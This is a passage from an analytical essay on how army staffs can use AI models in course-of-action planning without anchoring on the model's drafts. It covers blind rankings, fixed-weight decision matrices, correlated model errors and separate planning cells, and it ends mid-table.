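Under US Army doctrine, the staff should tell the commander which COA it prefers. According to an MDMP handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members assess how their information affects COA development and "apply it to any recommendations they make". This duty belongs to the officers, so a model can leave the options unranked without breaking any rule. But the staff does not meet its duty if it gives the commander the model's unranked list without adding a recommendation.

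Commanders need the alternatives as well as the recommendation. *What Are My Options?* (From the Green Notebook, 2024), an essay on how staff officers should talk to commanders, argues that presenting one COA as the "solution" cuts short the discussion of risk. A commander may accept more risk in one phase of an operation than in the next. According to Brender, rejected COAs can also become backup plans or deception plans, and the deceptions are believable because the COAs could have worked. For example, a brigade that crosses in the south at night could use the rejected northern crossing as a feint.

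However, an officer who must recommend a COA by a deadline has a reason to get around unranked options, and can do so by typing "which is best?" *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A flat ban on asking the model to choose would be easy to break and would lose any value its ranking has.

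A better compromise is to let the model rank the COAs but keep the result closed until the staff has ranked them too:

1. Once all the COAs are on the same form, including those the officers wrote, someone outside the planning team gives them to the model without the authors' names. The model ranks them and gives its reasons, and nobody on the planning team sees the result.
2. The officers read the COAs in shuffled order, rank them and write down which one they recommend and why.
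3. They open the model's ranking. If its first choice differs from theirs, they check the model's reasons.
4. The commander hears the staff's recommendation, along with any disagreement that the staff could not settle.

Suppose the staff recommends the southern crossing with a feint, and the model ranks it last because the feint would use smoke that the real crossing needs. An officer can check the smoke supply in a few minutes. If the model's only reason is that simple plans are more robust, the commander can weigh that as a familiar principle. The person who runs the ranking should repeat it with the COAs in a different order, because a first choice that changes with the order should carry little weight.

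No experiment has tested this procedure. The trials of second opinions suggest it could fail in two ways. The officers might defend their choice and ignore the ranking, as the veterinary radiologists mostly did with the AI's output, or they might drop their recommendation as soon as they see the model disagrees. Requiring a written reason for any change after step 3 would at least let the commander see which had happened.

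## Structured comparison and weighted decision matrices

Once a staff has several COAs, from its officers, a model or both, it usually compares them in a decision matrix. A staff that sets the weights late can make almost any COA win, even though the totals look objective. Fixing the criteria and weights before anyone sees a COA prevents this. Adding a bad COA can also change which of the good ones wins, and scoring on measured scales prevents that. Experiments provide some evidence that arguing against an anchor reduces its effect, and less evidence that filling in a matrix does.

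### From criteria to a total

The staff chooses, defines and weights its criteria, then scores every COA on them after the wargame, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each COA. The scores are often just ranks. *6-16 Rank Comparison*, a page of Marine Corps University planning courseware, has planners rank the COAs on each criterion and favour the one with the lowest total. According to the course, this minimizes "perceptual bias and intuitive insight".

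Suppose the brigade has three COAs. The model drafted A, which crosses in the north at dawn behind smoke. The officers drafted B, which crosses in the south at nightfall. The model also drafted C, which starts the same southern crossing at 3 a.m., so its last units cross in daylight. The commander cares most about speed and casualties and gives each a weight of 2. The figures below are invented estimates, with each COA's rank in brackets.

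| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to get the brigade across | 2 | 6 (1) | 8 (2) | 10 (3) |
| Supply trucks across by the next evening | 1 | 160 (1) | 100 (2) | 80 (3) |
| Vehicles stuck or broken down | 1 | 4 (1) | 20 (2) | 24 (3) |
| Expected casualties | 2 | 150 (3) | 60 (1) | 80 (2) |
| Hours in enemy view | 1 | 4 (3) | 0 (1) | 2 (2) |
| **Weighted total of ranks** | | **13** | **11** | **18** |

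B's total is 2×2 + 2 + 2 + 2×1 + 1 = 11, the lowest, so the staff recommends B.

These totals are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. Army Chemical Review (2016), a professional journal, warns officers that the inputs are largely subjective and that they cannot rely on the matrix alone. The Dupuy Institute notes that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, so a figure such as expected casualties depends heavily on judgement.

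### How an anchor gets into the matrix

If officers follow Champion's advice and ask the model for criteria, a model that has proposed the northern crossing may well list speed, momentum and ease of supply, which all favour a good road. Speed and momentum are nearly the same, so listing both counts one advantage twice. The brigade's matrix makes a similar double count in B's favour, because time in enemy view is one of the main causes of casualties.

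The weights are even easier to skew. If the staff moves one point of weight from casualties to speed, A wins with the lower total, 11 to 12. Both sets of weights are easy to defend. Any COA that ranks first on some criterion can win if that criterion gets enough weight, because each extra point adds 1 to its total and at least 2 to every other COA's. Officers who have anchored on A can therefore discuss the weights in good faith and stop once A is ahead.

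A single weight can also be so large that the other criteria no longer matter. Army Chemical Review finds this over-weighting most common with three or fewer criteria. In one of its tables, which weights three criteria at 6, 3 and 2, the lower total wins. COA A scores 16 and beats COA B, which scores 17, although COA B is better on two of the three criteria. When a staff ranks only two COAs, a criterion decides the result alone if its weight exceeds all the others combined. Brender, who prefers three criteria, lets planners make one criterion two or three times as important as another. That range allows weights of 3, 1 and 1, with which the two lighter criteria could not change the choice between two COAs.

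The model may also supply the scores, as COA-GPT, the Army's experimental planning software, does for the COAs it generates. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, reports in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) that the software adds 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain, subtracts 10 for losing friendly units, and counts casualties on both sides. Gallitelli compares this scoring to the body counts of the Vietnam War and warns that the scores can give commanders an illusion of objectivity. A plan that avoids unnecessary fighting may score worse than one that destroys more of the enemy.

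AI scorers may also be more generous than human ones. In clinical studies they have tended to give higher marks, according to *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026). If the model scores its own COAs while the officers score theirs, that generosity favours the model's COAs. A staff that wants scores from a model should have it score every COA, one criterion at a time, without being told who wrote each one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores criteria separately to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. Judging single qualities also seems to produce more agreement, though judges who agree can still be wrong. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), AI judges agreed more often about particular attributes of an answer than about which answer was better overall, and so did seven human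 raters on a small set of cases.

Showing people the reasoning behind an AI's score does not necessarily reduce anchoring. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting sale prices in which a standard breakdown of how each feature affected the AI's estimate tended to keep people closer to that estimate. A decision matrix that an AI has filled in is a similar kind of breakdown.

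### Setting the weights before any COA exists

Officers can adjust the weights to suit a favourite only if they know how the COAs rank. If the commander approves the criteria, definitions and weights before any COA exists, nobody can tell which plan they will help. The commander also has to approve them before the model produces its first draft, because anyone who has read that draft knows its strengths, such as speed, and could give them more weight.

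The US Army's planning guide puts the evaluation criteria in mission analysis, which is early enough if the AI model has not yet produced a plan. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander specifies them later, before the wargame but during COA development, when the planners may already have a favourite. One of the commander's sample criteria is how well each COA "generates tempo", which leaves room to decide afterwards what tempo means. A measurable criterion, such as "hours from the first vehicle on the bridge to the last one off it", would prevent this.

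Brender's method fits the early deadline well because the staff takes its criteria from the risks it lists to generate its COAs. Where possible, it states these risks in countable terms, such as enemy weapons or gallons of fuel, and it later scores the COAs on the two to four highest risks. Risks to the mission, such as being late, always get more weight than risks to the force, such as casualties. Whether or not that priority is right, a fixed rule makes it harder to adjust the weights to favor a particular plan.

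Sometimes a staff has good reason to change its criteria. The wargame might show that a farm track collapses after fifty heavy vehicles, a risk that none of the criteria covered. The staff can then add the criterion, score every course of action on it, and show the commander the totals before and after the change. If the new criterion reverses the result, the commander should hear who proposed it and why.

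### How a throwaway changes the winner

Setting the weights early does not fix a flaw in adding up ranks. In a simple example, all five criteria in the brigade's matrix have a weight of 1. The options rank A, B, C on three criteria and B, C, A on the other two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with C in the matrix | 3×1 + 2×3 = 9 | 3×2 + 2×1 = 8 | 3×3 + 2×2 = 13 |
| Total without C | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | 3×2 + 2×1 = 8 | – |

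B wins when C is in the matrix, but removing C makes A the winner by 7 to 8. Nobody would choose C, since B beats it on every criterion, yet including it changes which of the other two wins. The result also reverses under the commander's original weights, where B wins by 11 to 13 with C and loses by 11 to 10 without it.

This happens because ranks show how many COAs lie between two plans, not how far apart the plans are. On casualties and time in enemy view, C ranks between B and A, which moves A from second to third. On the other criteria, C ranks last, so the other plans' ranks don't change.

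C is a slightly worse copy of B. A copy that ranks just behind its original on every criterion never lowers the original's rank, but it moves a rival down one place wherever the rival ranks below the original. Here the copy helped the officers' plan. If the model had instead supplied a worse copy of A, A would have won by 7 to 11. A staff that anchors on one plan and produces variations on it, such as the three double crossings, may therefore tilt the matrix towards the best of them. Asking for several unranked options can have the same effect if the model pads the list with near-copies.

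Before ranking the COAs, the staff should remove any that another beats on every criterion. That would eliminate C, but not a near-copy that is better on one minor point.

### Measured scales and weights for the range

Scoring on a measured scale avoids the problem. The staff fixes a worst and a best plausible outcome for each criterion and gives a COA points for how far it gets from one to the other:

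score = 100 × (worst − outcome) / (worst − best)

If the scale for crossing time runs from 12 hours (0 points) to 4 hours (100 points), A gets 100 × (12 − 6) / (12 − 4) = 75 points for its 6 hours. The option with the highest total now ranks first.

The weights have to reflect these ranges. The commander should consider how much cutting the time from 12 hours to 4 is worth compared with cutting casualties from 200 to none. Asking whether speed matters more than casualties is too vague. If every workable crossing took between 7 and 8 hours, speed would deserve little weight in this decision, however much it matters in war generally.

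| Criterion | Worst to best | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to cross | 12 to 4 | 30% | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Supply trucks | 0 to 200 | 10% | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Vehicles stuck | 40 to 0 | 10% | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Casualties | 200 to 0 | 40% | 25 | 70 | 60 |
| Hours in enemy view | 5 to 0 | 10% | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **51.5** | **63** | **45.5** |

B wins, and removing C leaves the other two totals unchanged. This holds only if the staff fixes the ends of each scale in advance. If it used the best and worst COAs in the matrix as the ends, adding or dropping a COA could again change the others' scores.

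Measured scales also let the staff work out the trade-offs that the weights imply. Here one hour is worth 30/8 = 3.75 points and one casualty 40/200 = 0.2 points, so the commander is treating an hour saved as worth about 19 casualties. Working this out is useful because many commanders would want to reconsider it. The staff can also check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice. B leads by 11.5 points, so its expected casualties would have to rise from 60 to about 118 for A to tie.

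Brender lets the staff choose whether to show ranks or numbers. In one example, suppressing the enemy's air defences gives sixty minutes without enemy fire and a deception gives thirty. Ranks would show only which came first and which second, as they would if the gap were one minute. Numbers are more informative, but they take longer to produce and can look more certain than they are. A staff using them may also be tempted to leave out whatever it cannot count, such as the enemy's will to fight.

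### Arguing against the anchor

A matrix forces officers to assess every COA against every criterion, which might weaken an anchor. Psychologists have tested a more direct method, "consider the opposite", in which people list reasons why the anchor could be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel, suggested that it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what it was worth. Before asking for the estimate, the experimenter asked half of them for arguments against the suggested price.

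| Average estimate, in marks | Told 5,000 | Told 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments first | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Listing counterarguments cut the gap by two-thirds among experienced people who had the car in front of them. Part of the effect may have come from the wording, since the experimenter introduced the question by saying that a friend thought the price too high or too low, which was itself a piece of advice.

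A second experiment, with 31 students, left out the friend. The students estimated two political probabilities after comparing each with a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some listed arguments for a high probability, some for a low one, and some listed none. The arguments moved their estimates in the expected direction, but the gap between the two anchors did not change significantly. Arguing against an anchor therefore seems to offset its pull without removing it. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also spoil a judgement that was already accurate.

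A staff should therefore ask for counterarguments to every COA. If officers argue only against the model's plan, they may reject it when it is right. The method may also be weakest against a plan that looks reasonable, as a model's draft usually does and the double crossing did. The car experts thought of an average of 1.3 arguments against the low price, which was close to what a dealer would pay, and 2.7 against the high one.

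Mussweiler and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which telling people about anchoring, including the direction of its pull, did not reduce it.

### A matrix for intelligence analysts

Analysis of competing hypotheses is an intelligence method that resembles COA comparison. Analysts put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. They then add up only the negative ratings and favour the hypothesis with the fewest points against it.

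Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge how likely it was that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. On a probability scale from 0 to 1, those using the method were off by 0.26 on average and the others by 0.21. Random answers would have been off by 0.33. The study found no sign of a benefit from the method, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

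The method helped analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But their conclusions were no more accurate, and the adding rule may be one reason, because it counts only the evidence against a hypothesis. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore loses to one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Summed ranks discard a different kind of useful information.

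The trial did not cleanly compare analysts who used a matrix with analysts who did not. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported in a further analysis of the trial, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, that most of the analysts left to their own methods had drawn up a similar table anyway. The analysts also received no anchor to resist.

Adjusting the analysts' answers arithmetically afterwards worked much better. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Correcting this and averaging all 50 analysts' answers cut the average error by 61%, to 0.09. Much of that improvement came from averaging itself, which also reduced the error of random answers, but averaging improved the ordering of the tribes only for the analysts' answers. Groups of about three analysts were enough to get most of the reduction in error. A staff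 could do the same with little effort by having three officers score a disputed criterion separately and averaging their scores.

### Scoring first and judging last

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend that executives use a procedure called the mediating assessments protocol. Executives choose the key criteria in advance, have people assess each one separately on the facts, and withhold any overall judgement until all the assessments are finished. In the brigade, the engineer would rate all the COAs on stuck vehicles, the logistics officer would rate them on supply, and neither would see the other's ratings. Nobody would say which plan they preferred until all the ratings were on the wall.

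The idea comes from the Israeli army, where Kahneman found in 1956 that interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted success poorly. He had the interviewers score six separate traits, and the plain average of those scores predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

That result comes from selecting recruits, and an army can later see which recruits did well. For strategic decisions, the protocol is a proposal supported by one venture capital firm's early experience. Members of the firm said it saved time and led to some better investments, but Kahneman and colleagues expected measuring its effects to take years. They also expected some leaders to dislike the protocol because they would find it mechanical.

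Partly for that reason, they advise decision makers to judge the finished profile as a whole rather than use explicit weights. Neumann (2021), by contrast, cites evidence that combining information by a rule can make predictions of people's performance 50% more accurate than combining it in one's head. But a brigade has no record of past river crossings against which to check such a rule. It could reasonably calculate the weighted total, let the commander overrule it, and record the reason. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest assessing make-or-break questions first, which for the brigade would include the number of bridges. A plan that needs two sets should never reach the matrix, because high marks for speed could hide that it is impossible.

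### Combining scores from officers and a model

Some recent work on AI advice suggests what to do when an officer and the model score a COA differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of using an AI on yes-or-no questions. A person can see the AI's answer and decide whether to accept it, or the person and the AI can answer separately and a second person can settle any disagreement. The second arrangement was more accurate. If people are right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is

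pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

With people right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this comes to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, better than either alone. Someone who sees the AI's answer could do as well if, when the two disagree, they accept 70% of its correct advice and reject 70% of its wrong advice. Someone who almost never changes an answer, like the veterinary radiologists, would stay close to 70%.

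A staff could use this for questions such as whether A or B will lose fewer vehicles. If the engineer and the model disagree, an officer who has seen neither answer decides. The gain would be smaller than the formula gives if the officers and the model make the same mistakes, for example by relying on the same faulty map.

*Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol, 2026), a trial registered in January 2026, comes closer to a staff scoring COAs. Assessors score a proposal's social impact, read an AI's text about it, and may then revise their score. Some get only evidence from the AI and others get arguments. The trial should show how far an AI's written assessment moves a score that someone has already recorded.

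## Separate planning cells without access to the model

A brigade can also split its planners into two cells, one with the model and one without, and keep their plans separate until both are complete. The second cell helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Giving it a model too would remove much of this benefit, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured the benefit with military staffs, although an experiment at the US Army's staff college used a similar set-up.

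### Two rooms, one river

Individual first drafts keep officers independent only until someone shares a more impressive one. Suppose twelve planners have each sketched a crossing, and the operations officer then shows them the model's plan for a double crossing, with phases and timings. The discussion will start from the model's plan, and the logistics officer may never mention the feint in their own sketch. The Modern War Institute article on one brigade's AI tools observes that a staff with a structured draft and a deadline "behaves fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs.

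When two cells plan in parallel and only one has access to the model, the model's draft can anchor only that cell. Both cells get the same order, maps and equipment list. Each writes at least one complete COA and lists the enemy options it has planned for, such as a night counterattack on the bridgehead by tanks hidden behind the hills. An officer who belongs to neither cell then compares the results.

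### What two cells miss together

Suppose each cell has a 30% chance of overlooking that counterattack. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the chance is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is each cell's chance of missing the option and r is the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for cells that always miss it together.

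| Correlation of errors | Both cells miss it | Improvement over one cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 points |
| 0.3 | 15% | 15 points |
| 0.6 | 22% | 8 points |
| 1 | 30% | none |

At a correlation of 0.6, the brigade has paid for a second cell and lost 60% of the benefit.

It may also become too confident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy is planning the counterattack, and neither cell mentions it. If the cells' errors are independent, the chance that the enemy is still planning it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 1), or about 8%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 18%, not much lower than the 23% that would remain if there were only one cell and it didn't mention the counterattack. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own and counts the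 overlap twice.

A weaker cell can be worth having. If the cell without the model misses half of all enemy options, and its errors correlate at only 0.3 with those of the cell using the model, both miss the counterattack about 22% of the time. Replacing it with a cell as good as the one using the model, but with an error correlation of 0.6, would do no better.

### Why cells that share a model err alike

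Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of one model fail together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Models read a record of the opening rounds and had to work out which of two hint conventions each player was using. Where the record contained some evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong differed much less, at 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus. If the Opus copies had made independent errors, that chance would have been 0.15%.

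When one copy of Opus was wrong, three others were all wrong too 78% of the time. That implies a correlation between two copies of at least (0.78 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or about 0.75. As models improve, they stop making the mistakes they were unsure about but keep making the ones that every copy shares. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus used 13 times as many tokens but was no more accurate on these players.

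Two planning cells using the model would differ more than two copies of the model reading the same record, because the cells' officers would ask different questions and correct different things. But both cells would probably start by giving the model the same order.

Using models from different companies only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they were from different companies.

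Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under this measure, two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The human figure comes from earlier research on different questions.

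A plan is more open-ended than a quiz answer, and researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers to open-ended questions are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models open-ended questions and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions, and any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. They still found some extra similarity when they used a stricter comparison. They also found that prompting can make answers more varied, so two cells that have to share a model should at least write their prompts separately.

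Removing the model does not make errors independent either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-launch program without communicating, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

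Two planning cells also share a specification, the order from higher headquarters. If the order does not make clear whether the brigade must hold the far bank by nightfall or only reach it, both cells may guess wrong. It is easier to clarify the order before dividing the staff.

### Fourteen students and a set of agents

The closest thing to a military test was at the Army's Command and General Staff College. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Weist and Kepley, an instructor and a student there, describe two teams that did mission analysis on the same problem. A staff of 14 students used standard methods, while a team of two students built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform, running models equivalent to GPT-4.1. One agent listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks, and another handled intelligence. A third combined their work into a timeline, a mission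 statement and proposed criteria for judging courses of action. A fourth turned everything into a briefing.

The staff took about 5 hours, although the times given for its stages add up to 5.5. The AI team took 2 hours, including one hour to set up the agents. The total was about 70 person-hours for the staff and 4 for the AI team.

Weist and Kepley report quality as "equivalence", where 100% means an exact match with the staff's products. The AI team's briefing scored 60% overall and 90% excluding the slides that relied on visuals. Its intelligence section scored 30%, because the agents could describe the terrain and the enemy but could not draw the maps. Weist and Kepley name no independent judges and do not mention blind grading.

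Equivalence is a poor measure for parallel cells because it counts every difference as a fault. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the staff's, but under this measure a better statement cannot score higher than an exact copy. They also write that the AI exposed hidden assumptions, but give no example. The one concrete gap they report is that the agents left out risk assessments, because their instructions were incomplete.

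The experiment therefore can't show whether the teams made different mistakes, or whether combining their work would have improved it. It also stopped before COA development, and the staff had "minimal AI support", so they were not strictly a cell without a model. The Air Force's DASH-2 exercise leaves a similar gap. Breaking Defense (2025) also compares speed, reporting that human planners produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

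A better test would be to plant, say, 20 constraints in the order and record which ones each team missed. Two teams that each missed six would have about two misses in common if their errors were independent, and about four if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

The college's experiment suggests that the cell with the model needs very few people, so a brigade could give the model to two officers and have the rest of the staff plan without it.

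### Disagreement by design

In research on group decisions, a nominal group is a set of people who work separately and pool their results afterwards. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cites research in which people who generated ideas in parallel rarely duplicated each other, even on narrow topics.

*Beyond AI advice* gives the best-measured effect of having people and an AI judge separately. Across 10 datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, separate judgements with a second person as tie-breaker led to the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often than people answering with the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI was wrong, however, they led to the right answer 11.9 points less often. Cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people, and the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.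 A planning cell without access to the model is therefore likely to share some of the model's errors.

Combining separate knowledge is difficult. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member of a group has some facts that the others lack, and only the combined facts point to the best choice. In the original experiment, 83% of groups chose correctly when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among the members. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested 135 groups of three on such a problem. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong option beforehand hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even if nobody had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively.

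Two older methods create disagreement deliberately. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone must also propose a rival plan, which Cosier considers a fundamental difference. Parallel cells resemble dialectical inquiry, except that neither cell writes its plan to oppose the other's.

Both methods have beaten consensus in experiments. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups using either method made better recommendations than their average member had made alone, while consensus groups did not. Valacich and Schwenk found in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one. But Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), who studied middle managers in *Experiential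 Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that the conflict methods improved the managers' decisions but made them less willing to accept those decisions.

The gains may be small. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, reports an experiment by Sniezek in which small groups of undergraduates made numerical estimates. Dialectical groups reduced their error by 1.3% and consensus groups by 0.8%. Groups that used Delphi, in which members make separate estimates over repeated rounds, reduced it by 2.3%, and groups that picked one member to decide reduced it by 7.5%. The chosen members would have done better without the discussion, which moved their estimates toward the group's average and raised their error by 8.5%.

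A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan, often from the enemy's point of view. Its members did not write the plan and have permission to criticise it. According to *Devil's Advocacy*, a guide to the technique of that name, a challenger in intelligence work first sets out the main judgement with its key assumptions and evidence, then builds the best case for an alternative.

Red teams are good at finding a plan's assumptions, such as a second set of bridging for a double crossing. But they start from the finished plan, so they are less likely than a parallel cell to come up with an alternative such as a feint. It makes sense to use a red team after the cells have combined their work into a single plan.

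There is limited evidence on how well such challenges work in practice. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017) found that these techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Attempts to set up a permanent challenger can also fail for organisational reasons. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article published by the CIA, describes how one attempt made after the Arab-Israeli war stalled.

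### How the second plan gets lost

The 9% figure assumes that the final plan keeps every enemy option that either cell found. Suppose the commander instead adopts the plan of the cell that briefs better, and briefing skill is unrelated to who spotted the counterattack. The chance of missing it is then 30%, the same as with one cell, however correlated the two cells' misses are.

The cell with the model may have an unfair advantage in such a contest, since fluent text is what models produce most easily. Hidden-profile research also predicts that a joint meeting will go badly, because groups tend to bargain over the preferences they arrive with and mention facts that everyone knows more often than facts that only one person knows. The meeting may therefore overlook what only one cell found, which is what the brigade set up separate cells to get.

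The officer comparing the plans could therefore list everything that appears in only one of them and have both cells address that list before anyone states a preference. If only the cell without the model planned for a counterattack, the other cell would have to either show why it cannot happen or change its plan. This officer should be one of the best available. Compared with receiving AI advice, strong performers in *Beyond AI advice* were 5.6 points more accurate when paired with another strong performer to settle disagreements, and 2.9 points less accurate when paired with a weak one.

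Separate cells are hard to staff because a brigade may have only one engineer. If that engineer advises both cells, a wrong bridge count ends up in both plans. Both cells can get facts from the engineer if someone else checks the important ones, but each should decide for itself how to use the bridges. A commander may also be tempted to assign whoever is free to the cell that works without the model. If that cell's plan is visibly poor, everyone will ignore all of it, even the parts that are right.

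Leaks between cells are easy to miss. The commander may visit both rooms and repeat a good idea, or a model may have drafted the intelligence summary that both cells read. Beaumaster and Schrater's analysis of forecasting data suggests that such contact matters. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Those who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. People may not have joined teams at random, so contact may not explain all of the difference. The training result may not apply to officers, because a career in one army shapes people more than a forecasting course does.

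Some contact between the cells may be useful later. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research in which partly connected subgroups did better than fully connected ones because they did not settle on one solution too early. In a longer operation, the cells could exchange plans once, then separate again to revise them.

### Cheaper forms

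The easiest substitute for a second cell is a second model, which needs no extra planners. It works best when a computer can check and combine the answers. When Ron and colleagues had three AI-written programs vote on each output, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, even though the programs shared some errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

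A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. Line-by-line voting wouldn't work for crossing plans anyway. A second model that disagrees may at least make it easier for people to resist the first. *More Isn't Always Better* found that one dissenting AI weakened the pressure to go along with the others, though decisions did not necessarily become more accurate.

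Having one officer plan without the model is probably a better use of people than having a full cell do so. Suppose the officer misses 60% of enemy options, the staff with the model misses 30%, and their errors correlate at 0.3. Together they miss about 25%. If a full cell without the model also missed 30%, it and the staff would together miss about 15% at the same correlation. The lone officer therefore provides about a third of the benefit with a small fraction of the people.

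That officer also brings real disagreement to the discussion. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, a single dissenter helped a group as much as complete disagreement did, although one dissenter in a group of three is a much larger minority than one in a group of twelve. According to published notes on *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, formal devil's advocacy may backfire, and authentic dissent works better. An officer who has spent the morning planning a southern crossing has an actual view to defend.

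The brigade should choose an officer with enough rank and experience for the others to listen, and give that officer the original order instead of the staff's summary. The officer's plan should go straight to whoever compares the plans. If it goes to the lead planner first, the staff can absorb the parts it likes and drop the rest before the commander knows there was a second plan.

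## Fitting staff-first drafting into short planning times

A staff can usually draft first even when time is short, as long as the draft is small and the model works in parallel. In a worked example with six hours until the operation, the headquarters has two hours for planning, and the staff's draft takes 18 minutes of that, mostly taken from the wargame. In one experiment, time pressure made people follow wrong AI advice more often, especially when they saw the advice before answering. Drafting first may therefore protect a staff most when planning time is shortest.

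### One third for the headquarters

The brigade at the river had 48 hours and kept 16 for its own planning. Under the U.S. Army planning guide, this time runs from when the higher order arrives to when the headquarters issues its own. The remaining two-thirds go to the battalions and companies, which have to plan, rehearse and move up to the river. The headquarters sends them warning orders, which are short early notices of what is coming, so they can start before the full order is ready.

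Staffs often use more than their third of the available time. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, describes this problem from experience as an observer and coach at an Army training center in Germany. The staffs there had usually just formed and were using the MDMP for the first or second time, and their inefficiency consistently cut into their subordinates' two-thirds. An extra drafting step could make this worse, so the time for it should come from the headquarters' own third.

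### Timetables for 24 hours and 6 hours

Pitts cites Army doctrine that proposes spending 30% of the available time on mission analysis and 20% on COA development. The timetables below apply those percentages to the headquarters' third of the time, but the finer divisions are invented.

| | 24 hours until the operation | 6 hours until the operation |
|---|---|---|
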